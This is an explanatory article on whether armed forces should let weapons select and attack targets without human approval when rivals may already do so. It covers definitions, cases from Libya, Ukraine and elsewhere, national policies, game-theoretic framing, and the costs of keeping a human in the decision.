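# Whether to delegate combat decisions to autonomous weapons when an adversary may have done so first

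## What does it mean to delegate a combat decision to a machine?

Armed forces delegate a combat decision to a machine when they let a weapon system select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Navies have faced this choice since the 1970s, when they began to mount radar-guided guns on warships as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. A ship's commander can have a crew member approve each firing, or can set the gun to find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) explains that the American version, the Phalanx, has an automatic setting because the time a crew member takes to approve a shot could be fatal to the ship.

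A missile that skims the waves comes over a ship's radar horizon at perhaps 25 to 30 kilometres. It covers that distance in about a minute and a half at just under the speed of sound, or in less than half a minute at three times the speed of sound. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, make sure it isn't a friendly aircraft, and fire.

Suppose the commander's intelligence officers suspect, but cannot confirm, that the adversary's newest missiles choose their own targets. An operator would fire a salvo towards a stretch of sea, and each missile would pick a ship when it arrived. Jamming the link to a distant operator would not stop such a missile, there may be nobody on the other side able to call it off, and a salvo could redistribute itself among the ships of a formation at the last moment. The crew would have as much time to respond as before, because a missile flies at the same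 speed whoever picked its target. If the commander still requires a person to approve each shot from the ship's gun, a slow crew may lose the ship. Without that approval, the gun may shoot at a friendly aircraft, as automated air defences have done, or at a foreign one before any fighting has begun. Rival states face the same choice across whole arsenals, and neither can be sure what the other has chosen.

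### Selecting and attacking

Nearly every modern weapon automates something, so "autonomous" needs a narrower meaning than "works by itself". The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

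The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons broadly, in contrast to autonomous ones. They may search for, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer themselves to the point of impact, provided that an operator has chosen the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a model of tank or aircraft does not. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at three destroyers seen leaving port, and autonomous when the operator fires it at any destroyer of that class, because the missile then selects the target.

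As late as March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. A group of government experts had been meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's chair told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target with force, without intervention by a human operating the system. The text is not binding, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quoted a campaigner's complaint that states had diluted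 it in the last hours. It is still a useful description because it draws the line in nearly the same place as the American directive. In a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explains that a formation chosen by the attackers is a specific group, whereas a system that finds its own targets within a class falls under the definition.

The two texts differ over the role of intent. The chair stressed that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, while the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. By capability, a ship's gun with an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when that mode is off. But delegation is a decision about how to use the weapon, so the navy delegates only when someone switches the mode on. This matters to a strategist because a rival can count the guns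 from outside but cannot tell whether the mode is on.

People do much of the target selection before an autonomous weapon is launched. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes the steps in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Humans decide what category of thing is a lawful target, build the profile that the system will compare with its sensor data, and set how close a match must be. But they cannot confirm in advance that the object in front of the sensor belongs to the category. They may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. The machine gathers the information and makes that identification, which can go wrong in a particular place at a particular moment. Armies therefore delegate more than the phrase "humans set the parameters" suggests,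 though less than is implied by "the machine decides whom to kill".

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion sorts weapons by the human's place in a decision cycle, or "loop". The scheme comes from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and Leys adopts it as a starting point. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, no person can intervene in time. Only the first arrangement counts as human control. The other two are delegation, because nobody approves the individual attack.

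Whether a person is on the loop depends largely on whether they can intervene in time. Suppose a gun opens fire four seconds after its computer classifies an object as a missile, but the sailor at the console needs eight seconds to see the classification, doubt it and press the stop button. That sailor is on the loop according to the manual but out of it in practice. Leys writes that the supervising human becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous" once the loop moves too quickly for human reactions. A weapon therefore can't be categorized by its design alone. The same gun with the same crew may leave a person on the loop against a slow drone and out of it against a fast missile, so an adversary who buys faster missiles can push the human out without any change in the defender's policy.

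The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has objected to describing systems by degrees of control, because it believes this draws attention to the computer and away from the collaboration between computer and operator. It also argues that one system may have different amounts of control over different parts of a mission, and that these amounts may change during the mission. Engineers do have to think this way. The loops are still more useful for the strategic question, because an adversary fears that nobody can stop the next shot, and a political leader in a crisis wants to know whether somebody still can.

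### Degrees of delegation

One commander may delegate much more of a combat decision to a machine than another. A commander who uses the ship's gun delegates relatively little. The gun fires only at objects that are already attacking the ship, flying towards it at great speed and within a short distance of the hull, and only while the commander leaves the mode on. Few other things on or over the sea look like an incoming missile, though some do.

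At the far end are weapons that search for their own targets. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack, can be launched into a designated area without prior intelligence on where any target is. It circles there, comparing any radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. It dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. Its limits are wider than those of the ship's gun in every respect except target type, since only certain radars fit the library. Rafael's SPICE-250, also Israeli, loosens that limit too. The Lieber Institute article explains that it learns the visual features of a type of target before the strike and matches what its camera sees against them, and that its users can set a policy for attacking secondary targets. Civilian objects are easier to mistake for a target by their appearance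 than by a radar signature.

People tend to forget that how long a weapon operates also affects how much is delegated to it. Leys gives the example of the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that lies underwater until it detects the sonar signature of an enemy vessel. The political situation may change between the day a commander lays it and the day it fires. The longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the less the person who activates it knows about what it will encounter, and the less their approval at activation can substitute for approving each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross draws the same conclusion for legal reasons and wants strict limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and situations of use.

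American policy is more lenient towards autonomous weapons used for defence than for attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that engage objects rather than people to protect bases and crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption makes sense because the attacker has already chosen the time and place, and a defender who does nothing suffers the loss. But the exemption also covers supervised weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, which makes the line between defence and attack less clear. Under the directive, a weapon that protects an uncrewed boat off another country's coast is defensive, but that country's navy may well see it as offensive.

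### Three levels of decision

Combat decisions also differ in scale. The lowest level is the single engagement, such as whether to fire at a particular missile, radar or boat. The next is the conduct of a battle, where commanders decide which forces go where, in what order they strike and when they withdraw. A study sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed autonomous battle-management systems that would recommend courses of action to a commander in the air and help direct human and robotic pilots. The commander would still decide, at least formally. But if recommendations arrive faster than anyone can examine them, approval becomes a habit, and a staff can end up delegating the battle without having decided to. The highest level is the choice to go to war or to use nuclear weapons. Leys expects political leaders to keep that choice, but notes that their information and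 options will come from commanders who already share their own decisions with computers.

Strategists debating whether to match an adversary's autonomous weapons mostly argue about the single engagement, which is the main subject here. Nuclear use serves as an analogy because nuclear planners have long worried that a leader who takes time to think may lose the means to respond, and have asked whether an automatic response would deter an attack or cause a catastrophe by mistake. It is also an extreme case, because a single mistaken nuclear launch may leave no one alive to learn from it. A force makes thousands of engagement decisions and can survive and learn from many of its errors, so arguments that hold for single engagements need not hold for nuclear use, or the reverse.

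The levels can overlap, though. When a gun fires on its own at an aircraft in the middle of a war, the shot is one engagement decision among many, but in a tense week before any war, the same shot may settle a question that belonged to a head of government.

### The vocabulary of games

Whether a side should delegate depends partly on what the other side does. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. For example, two bakeries on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. The bakers are the *players*, and their *payoffs* are the weekly profits, in hundreds of euros, from each pair of choices. The table shows one baker's profits; the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

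| This baker's choice | Rival stays closed | Rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 10 | 6 |
| Open | 14 | 8 |

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other does. Opening is a baker's best reply if the rival stays closed (14 against 10) and also if the rival opens (8 against 6). A choice that is the best reply whatever the other side does is a *dominant choice*, and a baker who has one needs no information about the rival. Both bakers open and earn 8 each. That pair of choices is an *equilibrium* because neither gains by changing alone, since the one who closed again would drop to 6. Both would earn 10 if they both closed on Sundays, but neither can bring that about alone.

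Suppose customers value the quiet Sunday and punish a baker who breaks it alone, so that opening against a closed rival brings in 9 instead of 14. A baker now does better to stay closed if the rival is closed (10 against 9), but still does better to open if the rival is open (8 against 6), so neither choice is dominant. There are two equilibria, one with both shops closed and one with both open, and each baker wants to do whatever the other does.

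In this second street, a baker's best choice depends heavily on what the baker expects the rival to do. If the rival's decision is still unknown, the baker can compare *expected values* by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will open. Opening is then worth 8*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − *p*. Staying closed is worth 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 4*p*. Opening has the higher expected value when *p* exceeds one third. A baker who thinks the rival will probably stay closed may therefore open anyway, and two bakers who would both prefer that neither open on Sundays can end up opening because each sees, say, a 40 percent chance that the other will.

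Much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons is over whether delegation is a dominant strategy for rival states, meaning it is the best choice whatever the adversary does, or is best only when the adversary has delegated too. If it is dominant, a state doesn't need to know what its adversary has done; otherwise, the decision depends on the state's estimate of what the adversary has done and on what could change that estimate.

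The choice can also do harm on two timescales. In an arms race, each side builds or fields more weapons over months and years because the other does, and the damage may be limited to wasted money and worse weapons. Crisis instability exists when the forces already in place give rivals reasons to attack once a crisis begins, even if neither has added a weapon in years.

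## Which states have already delegated, and how do they cite their rivals?

Nearly half of the world's states own automatic air defences, which can attack without anyone approving the shot. POST, the office that advises the British Parliament on science and technology, cites an estimate of 89 countries. Some may keep the automatic mode off most of the time, so fewer than 89 may be delegating on a given day. Still, a planner can assume that a well-armed adversary has delegated missile defence, and few strategists object to this kind of delegation.

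The dispute is over weapons that search for targets and weapons that fire at people. POST notes that Israel guards its borders with fixed, uncrewed guns and that South Korea has hosted trials of them. These guns can aim and fire by themselves at people or vehicles that approach, but that doesn't show how often their operators let them. For most weapons outside air defence, claims of autonomous attack likewise tend to rest on what the weapon can do, or on the word of someone with an interest in the answer. Video is little help, because a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a computer picked the truck.

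### Libya, Ukraine and Russia

The most famous case, from Libya, is weak because autonomous attack is only inferred from how the weapons were reportedly set up. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on the previous year's fighting, in which the Tripoli government drove back the forces of the general Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, had hunted down retreating convoys, and that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link. It did not state that a Kargu-2 was in its autonomous mode when it struck, or that one had killed anybody, but many newspapers took the report to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. The head of the manufacturer, STM, later insisted that the drone cannot select and attack a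 target unless an operator presses a button, although the firm's own advertising had emphasized its machine learning.

In Ukraine, the pressure to delegate comes from jamming. Pilots fly attack drones by radio, and both armies jam radio links heavily near the front. One remedy is software that can take over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and if the link then fails, the drone tracks the vehicle and steers into it. A person still chooses the target in that case. The choice is delegated only when the link fails earlier and the drone finds a target by itself. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to find their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, but names no unit, date or strike.

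According to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can use computer vision to search for preset types of military target without human confirmation. In October 2023 its developer told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces had used it this way on a small scale. The company was in a position to know, but it also had a commercial interest in making the claim. TecnoAndroid also quotes a senior British military official as saying in December 2025 that machines were already hunting humans on the Ukrainian battlefield.

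Suspicion that Russia has delegated combat decisions has centred on the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and dives on its target. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Βρετανία* (2026), writes that Russia reportedly uses Lancets with advanced autonomous targeting, but that the human role in the final decision remains unclear. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, searches for and selects targets by itself. It published a list of the drone's components, including a commercial computing module powerful enough to run image recognition. The module makes autonomous attack possible, but does not establish whether Russian crews allow it. Ukraine has a reason to say they do, since it wants its partners to stop such parts from reaching Russia.

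Drone incidents and casualty figures from this war are weak evidence of autonomy. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid mentions, as one possible explanation, that Russian jamming had disrupted their autonomous systems. That may be right, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates and doesn't select targets can also go astray when it loses satellite navigation. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times, but that figure includes drones that pilots steer by hand. Both armies have probably let some drones pick their own targets, since both have the means and a pressing reason to, but how often they do so is unknown.

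### China

Chinese strategists have written a great deal about AI in war, but very little use has been reported. They call the coming form of war "intelligentized". Virginia Bacay Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes it as integrating AI into command systems, information processing and operational planning, with less attention to autonomous weapons. The Chinese armed forces want to understand a situation and act before the opponent can respond. A force could do that and still have a person approve every attack.

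American officers sometimes describe Chinese intentions in starker terms. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped lead the US Army's modernisation command, told Jeff Schogol of the news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans, but the United States does not. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Israel's border guns can do much the same, so the example does not distinguish America's adversaries from its partners. Coffman was describing what these states are developing, and did not claim that any of them had fielded it.

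### American programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing such a weapon. The officials who cited China to justify the programme were worried about numbers and wanted "small, smart, cheap, and many" machines. A force can have many machines while people still approve what they attack.

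The Pentagon has since begun to build an organisation around such weapons. In April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a House committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. By 30 September he had announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command does not exist yet. The president could create it under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Brandi Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. Its deadlines include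 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to propose a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its initial operational capability.

The command's name suggests more delegation than its plans contain. The memo gives the command the mission of building and sustaining cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and of "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on shooting down a drone than the drone cost. People can still approve attacks under that mission. Hegseth's reasons were that war is changing faster than the process that supports it, and that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread the ability to carry out precise, low-cost strikes.

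The Army's plans come closer to delegation. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up a list of projects, including "autonomous fires", so that they reach the troops by fiscal year 2028. "Fires" is the Army's word for artillery and missile attack. The phrase could cover a launcher that drives and reloads itself while an officer picks the target, or one that also picks the target.

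What is known of the American war on Iran in 2026 suggests that AI supported human decisions, although the war is sometimes cited as a case of machines choosing whom to kill. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the American military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. If a person then approved each strike, the military did not formally delegate the decision. But Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the computer's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). If she is right, some states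 that consider themselves to be keeping human control are closer to delegation than their records would show.

### The rules

No American rule forbids delegation. Directive 3000.09, the source of the American definition, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 white paper, the US government explained that what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one system. A commander can also exercise this judgement well before an attack, by deciding how, when, where and why to send out a weapon, even if nobody approves the individual strike.

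The directive mostly requires testing and paperwork. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or go back to an operator. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the two rounds of senior approval in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. By law, the Pentagon must also tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, notify Congress of any waiver, and report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. American legislators may therefore learn whether their own side has delegated, but an adversary can't count on finding out.

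The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. In mid-September Oliverio still described the 2023 version as the one in force. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would tighten the directive by extending it to mission planning, where AI tools now propose targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

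President Trump has publicly stated a stricter rule than the directive's. According to Good Morning America (2026), he told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions. "It's a decision that a president has to make," he said. Presidents don't approve individual shots from a ship's gun, so he may have meant the decision to go to war or to use nuclear weapons. An adversary can learn little from the remark about what American weapons will do in battle.

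China has called for a ban, but one that would cover very few weapons. Its 2018 position paper for the talks in Geneva said that the weapons of concern must be lethal, operate without human involvement during the entire process, be impossible to switch off once started, be indiscriminate, and be able to learn beyond what people expect of them. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A drone that finds and attacks radars by itself falls outside this definition if its owner can recall it. The Chinese delegation also spoke of banning only the use of such weapons, not their development. China can therefore support its own ban and still delegate many combat decisions to machines.

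Russian diplomats have argued for years that existing law is enough without a new treaty, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Neither Russia nor China had signed the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI when Bajak wrote in 2023. In effect, all three powers allow themselves to delegate combat decisions and differ mainly in how much procedure they have published.

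### The adversary in the argument

Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, made the best-known case for matching rivals in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer (2017) quote him at length in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. He said the United States "will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber attacks and electronic warfare. But he added that America might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would have to decide how best to compete. He admitted that the Pentagon had not fully worked this out.

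Robert Work stated a policy of restraint and said any departure from it would depend on what a rival was willing to do. He did not claim that a rival had already delegated combat decisions to machines, or that the United States should do the same if one did.

Ten years later the Pentagon put a version of the argument into its doctrine. In April 2026, without telling the public, it revised its principles for joint targeting, the procedures by which the American armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News obtained the text and reported on it in June, in an article available from NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the drafters foresee a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put the human on the loop, which is already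 delegation. The drafters add that the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require the force "to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Work was worried about a rival that is willing to delegate, while the doctrine refers to a rival that is getting better at AI. A country can make great advances in AI and still have a person approve every attack. If those advances are reason enough to delegate, then delegation starts to look like a dominant choice, whatever the rival decides about human control. The passage is not an order to delegate, since the drafters say "may" and elsewhere warn against relying on AI output without human oversight. But officers will plan with it in mind, and foreign officers can now read about it in the press.

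A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which concerns the future. But the official's claim is true only if "AI technologies" excludes systems like the Phalanx, which in automatic mode selects and strikes targets by the department's own definition.

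The British government has long said that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. A 2022 policy paper calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That wording is open to interpretation, and *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, calls it "vague to the point of meaninglessness". In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began a review of its rules on autonomous systems, saying they were out of date. At the end of May, Charles Clover reported in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

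Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that he always says there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He said this was consistent with official policy and pointed out that some British missiles can already find and attack targets with limited human involvement. By October a new government was in office, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that it had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

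Carns wants a latent capability, meaning weapons that normally wait for approval but can quickly switch to attacking without it. This is more modest than standing delegation, and it suits a state that is unsure what its rival will do. But Carns is sure that adversaries won't care, a bolder claim than Work's that a competitor *might* be more willing to delegate. The war in Ukraine makes Carns's view more plausible than it would have been in 2016, but the public evidence on Russian drones is still unclear on this point.

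In the passages quoted here, Work, Carns and the doctrine all cite what a rival might do or is becoming able to do. None identifies a particular weapon that a rival has allowed to operate without human approval. The evidence may be classified. But a government that wants autonomous weapons for other reasons, such as to save on crews, would also have reason to cite a ruthless adversary, and the public cannot tell the two cases apart.

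Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that the "if we don't build it, they will" attitude ignores America's ability to set norms for others. She pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which smaller states created over the objections of major military powers and which, she said, those powers eventually came to respect. The landmine treaty is now a weaker example, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it, citing the threat from Russia.

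### Do authoritarian states delegate more readily?

In a speech in December 2015, Work argued that authoritarian governments will be drawn to full automation because they see people as the weak link in a military machine and do not trust them. As evidence he cited Soviet plans for a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network meant to find targets and direct long-range weapons at them with as little human involvement as possible. He thought democracies trust their soldiers more and would rather use machines to help them.

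A ruler who fears a coup or a mutiny has reason to want weapons that cannot desert or refuse an order. Such a ruler also faces less trouble from courts, legislators and newspapers when a machine kills the wrong people.

But the same distrust can also discourage delegation. A ruler who worries about subordinates acting without permission may worry just as much about a weapon doing so, particularly when a mistaken attack could start an unwanted war. On this view, authoritarian states keep decisions at the top and use AI to help headquarters see and direct more. This resembles the emphasis on command systems that Watson finds in Chinese writing. The Communist Party's insistence on its own control over the army also supports this view.

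The two views seem to conflict because "control" can mean control over people or over events. A drone that attacks only what headquarters has put in its target library takes the decision away from the lieutenant at the front, which gives more control to a ruler who fears disloyal officers. But nobody can call the drone back once jamming cuts its link, so a ruler who fears accidents loses control by using it. The theory's prediction therefore depends on which fear is stronger, and that may change between peacetime and a war that is going badly.

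The record so far does not support Work's view that authoritarian states are more likely to delegate. Israel sells the Harpy and has automatic guns on its border. The United States and Britain have the Phalanx, and the most direct claim of autonomous attack in the present war comes from a Ukrainian company. Circumstances seem to matter more than the form of government, since states have delegated when missiles were too fast for a crew or when jamming cut off the pilot. But democracies publish their directives and have reporters who ask about them, whereas a Chinese or Russian decision to delegate might leave no public trace. The known cases are therefore a poor sample. They show that democracies delegate, but not that authoritarian states delegate less.

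## What does a side lose by keeping humans in the decision?

A side that insists on human approval can be slower to act, because its people take time to decide while the enemy's weapon keeps moving. Its weapons also depend on a communications link to those people, which the enemy can jam. Both problems grow with the number of weapons, since every attack takes up some of an operator's attention and some radio capacity.

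### Delay

How much a delay matters depends on how much time there is to act. Suppose a ship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, and an officer needs 20 seconds to look at the track, rule out a friendly aircraft and approve a shot. A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives in about 83 seconds, so the decision takes up 24 percent of the available time. At 850 metres per second it arrives in about 29 seconds, and the same decision takes up 68 percent. If the target is instead a parked rocket launcher that a drone can watch for an hour, the decision takes up about half a percent.

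The machinery also needs time to react. In an example from Boord and Hoffman's textbook on missile defence, the defending system takes 10 seconds to react, and a missile at the speed of sound covers 3.43 kilometres in that time. A hypothetical air-defence system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) takes 8 seconds. The table adds 10 seconds of machine time to the officer's 20.

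| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s | Target watched for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 83 s | 29 s | 3,600 s |
| Share taken by the human decision | 24% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Time left after both delays | 53 s | none | 3,570 s |

If the ship waits 20 seconds for its officer, the faster missile strikes just before the ship can fire, and the ship may be lost. Without the officer, the ship would fire while the missile was still 16.5 kilometres away. An interceptor averaging 700 metres per second would meet it about 7.5 kilometres out, perhaps in time for a second shot if the first missed. Against the slower missile, a ship that waits for its officer still intercepts it about 11 kilometres out, so the delay only reduces the safety margin.

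The frigate USS *Stark* had more time than either of these imaginary ships. In May 1987 an Iraqi pilot fired an Exocet missile at it in the Persian Gulf from 22.5 nautical miles (about 42 kilometres) away, two minutes before impact. According to a timeline from Station HYPO, a naval history site, a lookout saw the launch but took it for something far away on the surface. With about a minute left, the crew was hailing the aircraft by radio, and the tactical action officer gave permission to arm the countermeasure launchers and put the Phalanx gun on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told that officer. The attack killed 37 sailors.

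*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001), an account of the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, concludes that the attack on the *Stark* showed the need for an instant response even in peacetime. But nobody on the ship spent those two minutes deciding whether to shoot down a missile, because the officer in charge didn't know there was one. An automatic gun might have saved the ship, but so might a lookout with a direct line to the right person. Some delays that seem to come from slow human decisions are caused by slow detection and reporting.

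### Jamming

A person can approve an attack only if the weapon can show them the target and receive their answer. Jammers break this link by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the pilot and drone use. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 7 to 11 seconds to cover that distance, and nobody can steer it during that time. Hills and buildings also block the link, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interfere with its drones. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, enough time for a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour to move 33 to 50 metres.

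Last-mile guidance software steers a drone into a target the pilot has marked. According to CSIS, it raises the share of drones that hit from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so Ukrainian forces can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews, not a controlled test, and some of the people interviewed sell the software. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not destroy a tank. Highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so it may only double their hit rate. The Christian Science Monitor cites similar numbers from a Ukrainian official, who told Reuters in July 2024 that hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, or as low as 10 percent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 percent.

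The figures suggest that steering software is very valuable under jamming. But a person still approves each attack, so the figures don't measure what a force gains by letting software choose the target. There seems to be no public measurement of that.

Delegation would help most when the link fails before the pilot has marked a target. But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could cause a drone to endanger friendly forces or civilians. Many reports of "AI drones" describe only guidance that assists a pilot. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank at 20 kilometres, a strike that would have failed "without the additional guidance". Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale spread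 of such guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

### More weapons than operators

If each approval takes 20 seconds, one operator can approve three attacks a minute. Three hundred drones that reach their targets in the same minute would need a hundred operators, each with a working link to the drones. This matters to Ukraine because Russia has many more soldiers. CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat.

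So far the shortage of operators for swarms is more a forecast than an observed problem. In early 2025 CSIS found only small-scale Ukrainian experiments with swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, and Euromaidan Press describes swarms as a long-term goal that is hard to reach. Equipment also limits a defense when many weapons arrive at once. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), points out that many warships have few fire-control channels, the equipment that guides interceptors to their targets. Attackers can exploit this by timing their missiles to arrive together, and taking the officer out of the decision would not add channels.

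### Can the slower side compete?

Military writers often describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster has a tempo advantage because the situation has changed by the time the slower side acts. A contributor to The Cipher Brief uses this cycle to argue that a side that requires human approval can't keep up with one that has removed it. Software can make observing and orienting almost instantaneous, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An opponent that lets machines decide would be faster by orders of magnitude, so human approval can be "a structural disadvantage" as well as a safeguard.

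The writer's best evidence comes from cyber attacks. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender whose staff take a day to review each repair will often be too late. This evidence may apply less to physical combat, where flight time and ammunition supply cause delays that cyber attacks mostly avoid. The writer also limits the claim to certain decisions in certain settings, and calls the case for lethal weapons harder. Watson also expects advantage to shift from firepower to speed of decision, but thinks it will go to the side that decides faster "without losing control".

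In much of war, other steps in a strike take longer than the decision to fire. Suppose a force needs 60 minutes to find a target, confirm it, move a launcher and fly a missile there, and 2 minutes to approve the strike. Removing the approval step would save about 3 percent of the total time. Ukraine's long-range drone strikes are an extreme case. An operator of the Lyutyi drone told CSIS that he usually works from a 15- to 20-page minute-by-minute mission plan. He described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Saving a few seconds of his time at the end would hardly change how many refineries Ukraine can hit in a month.

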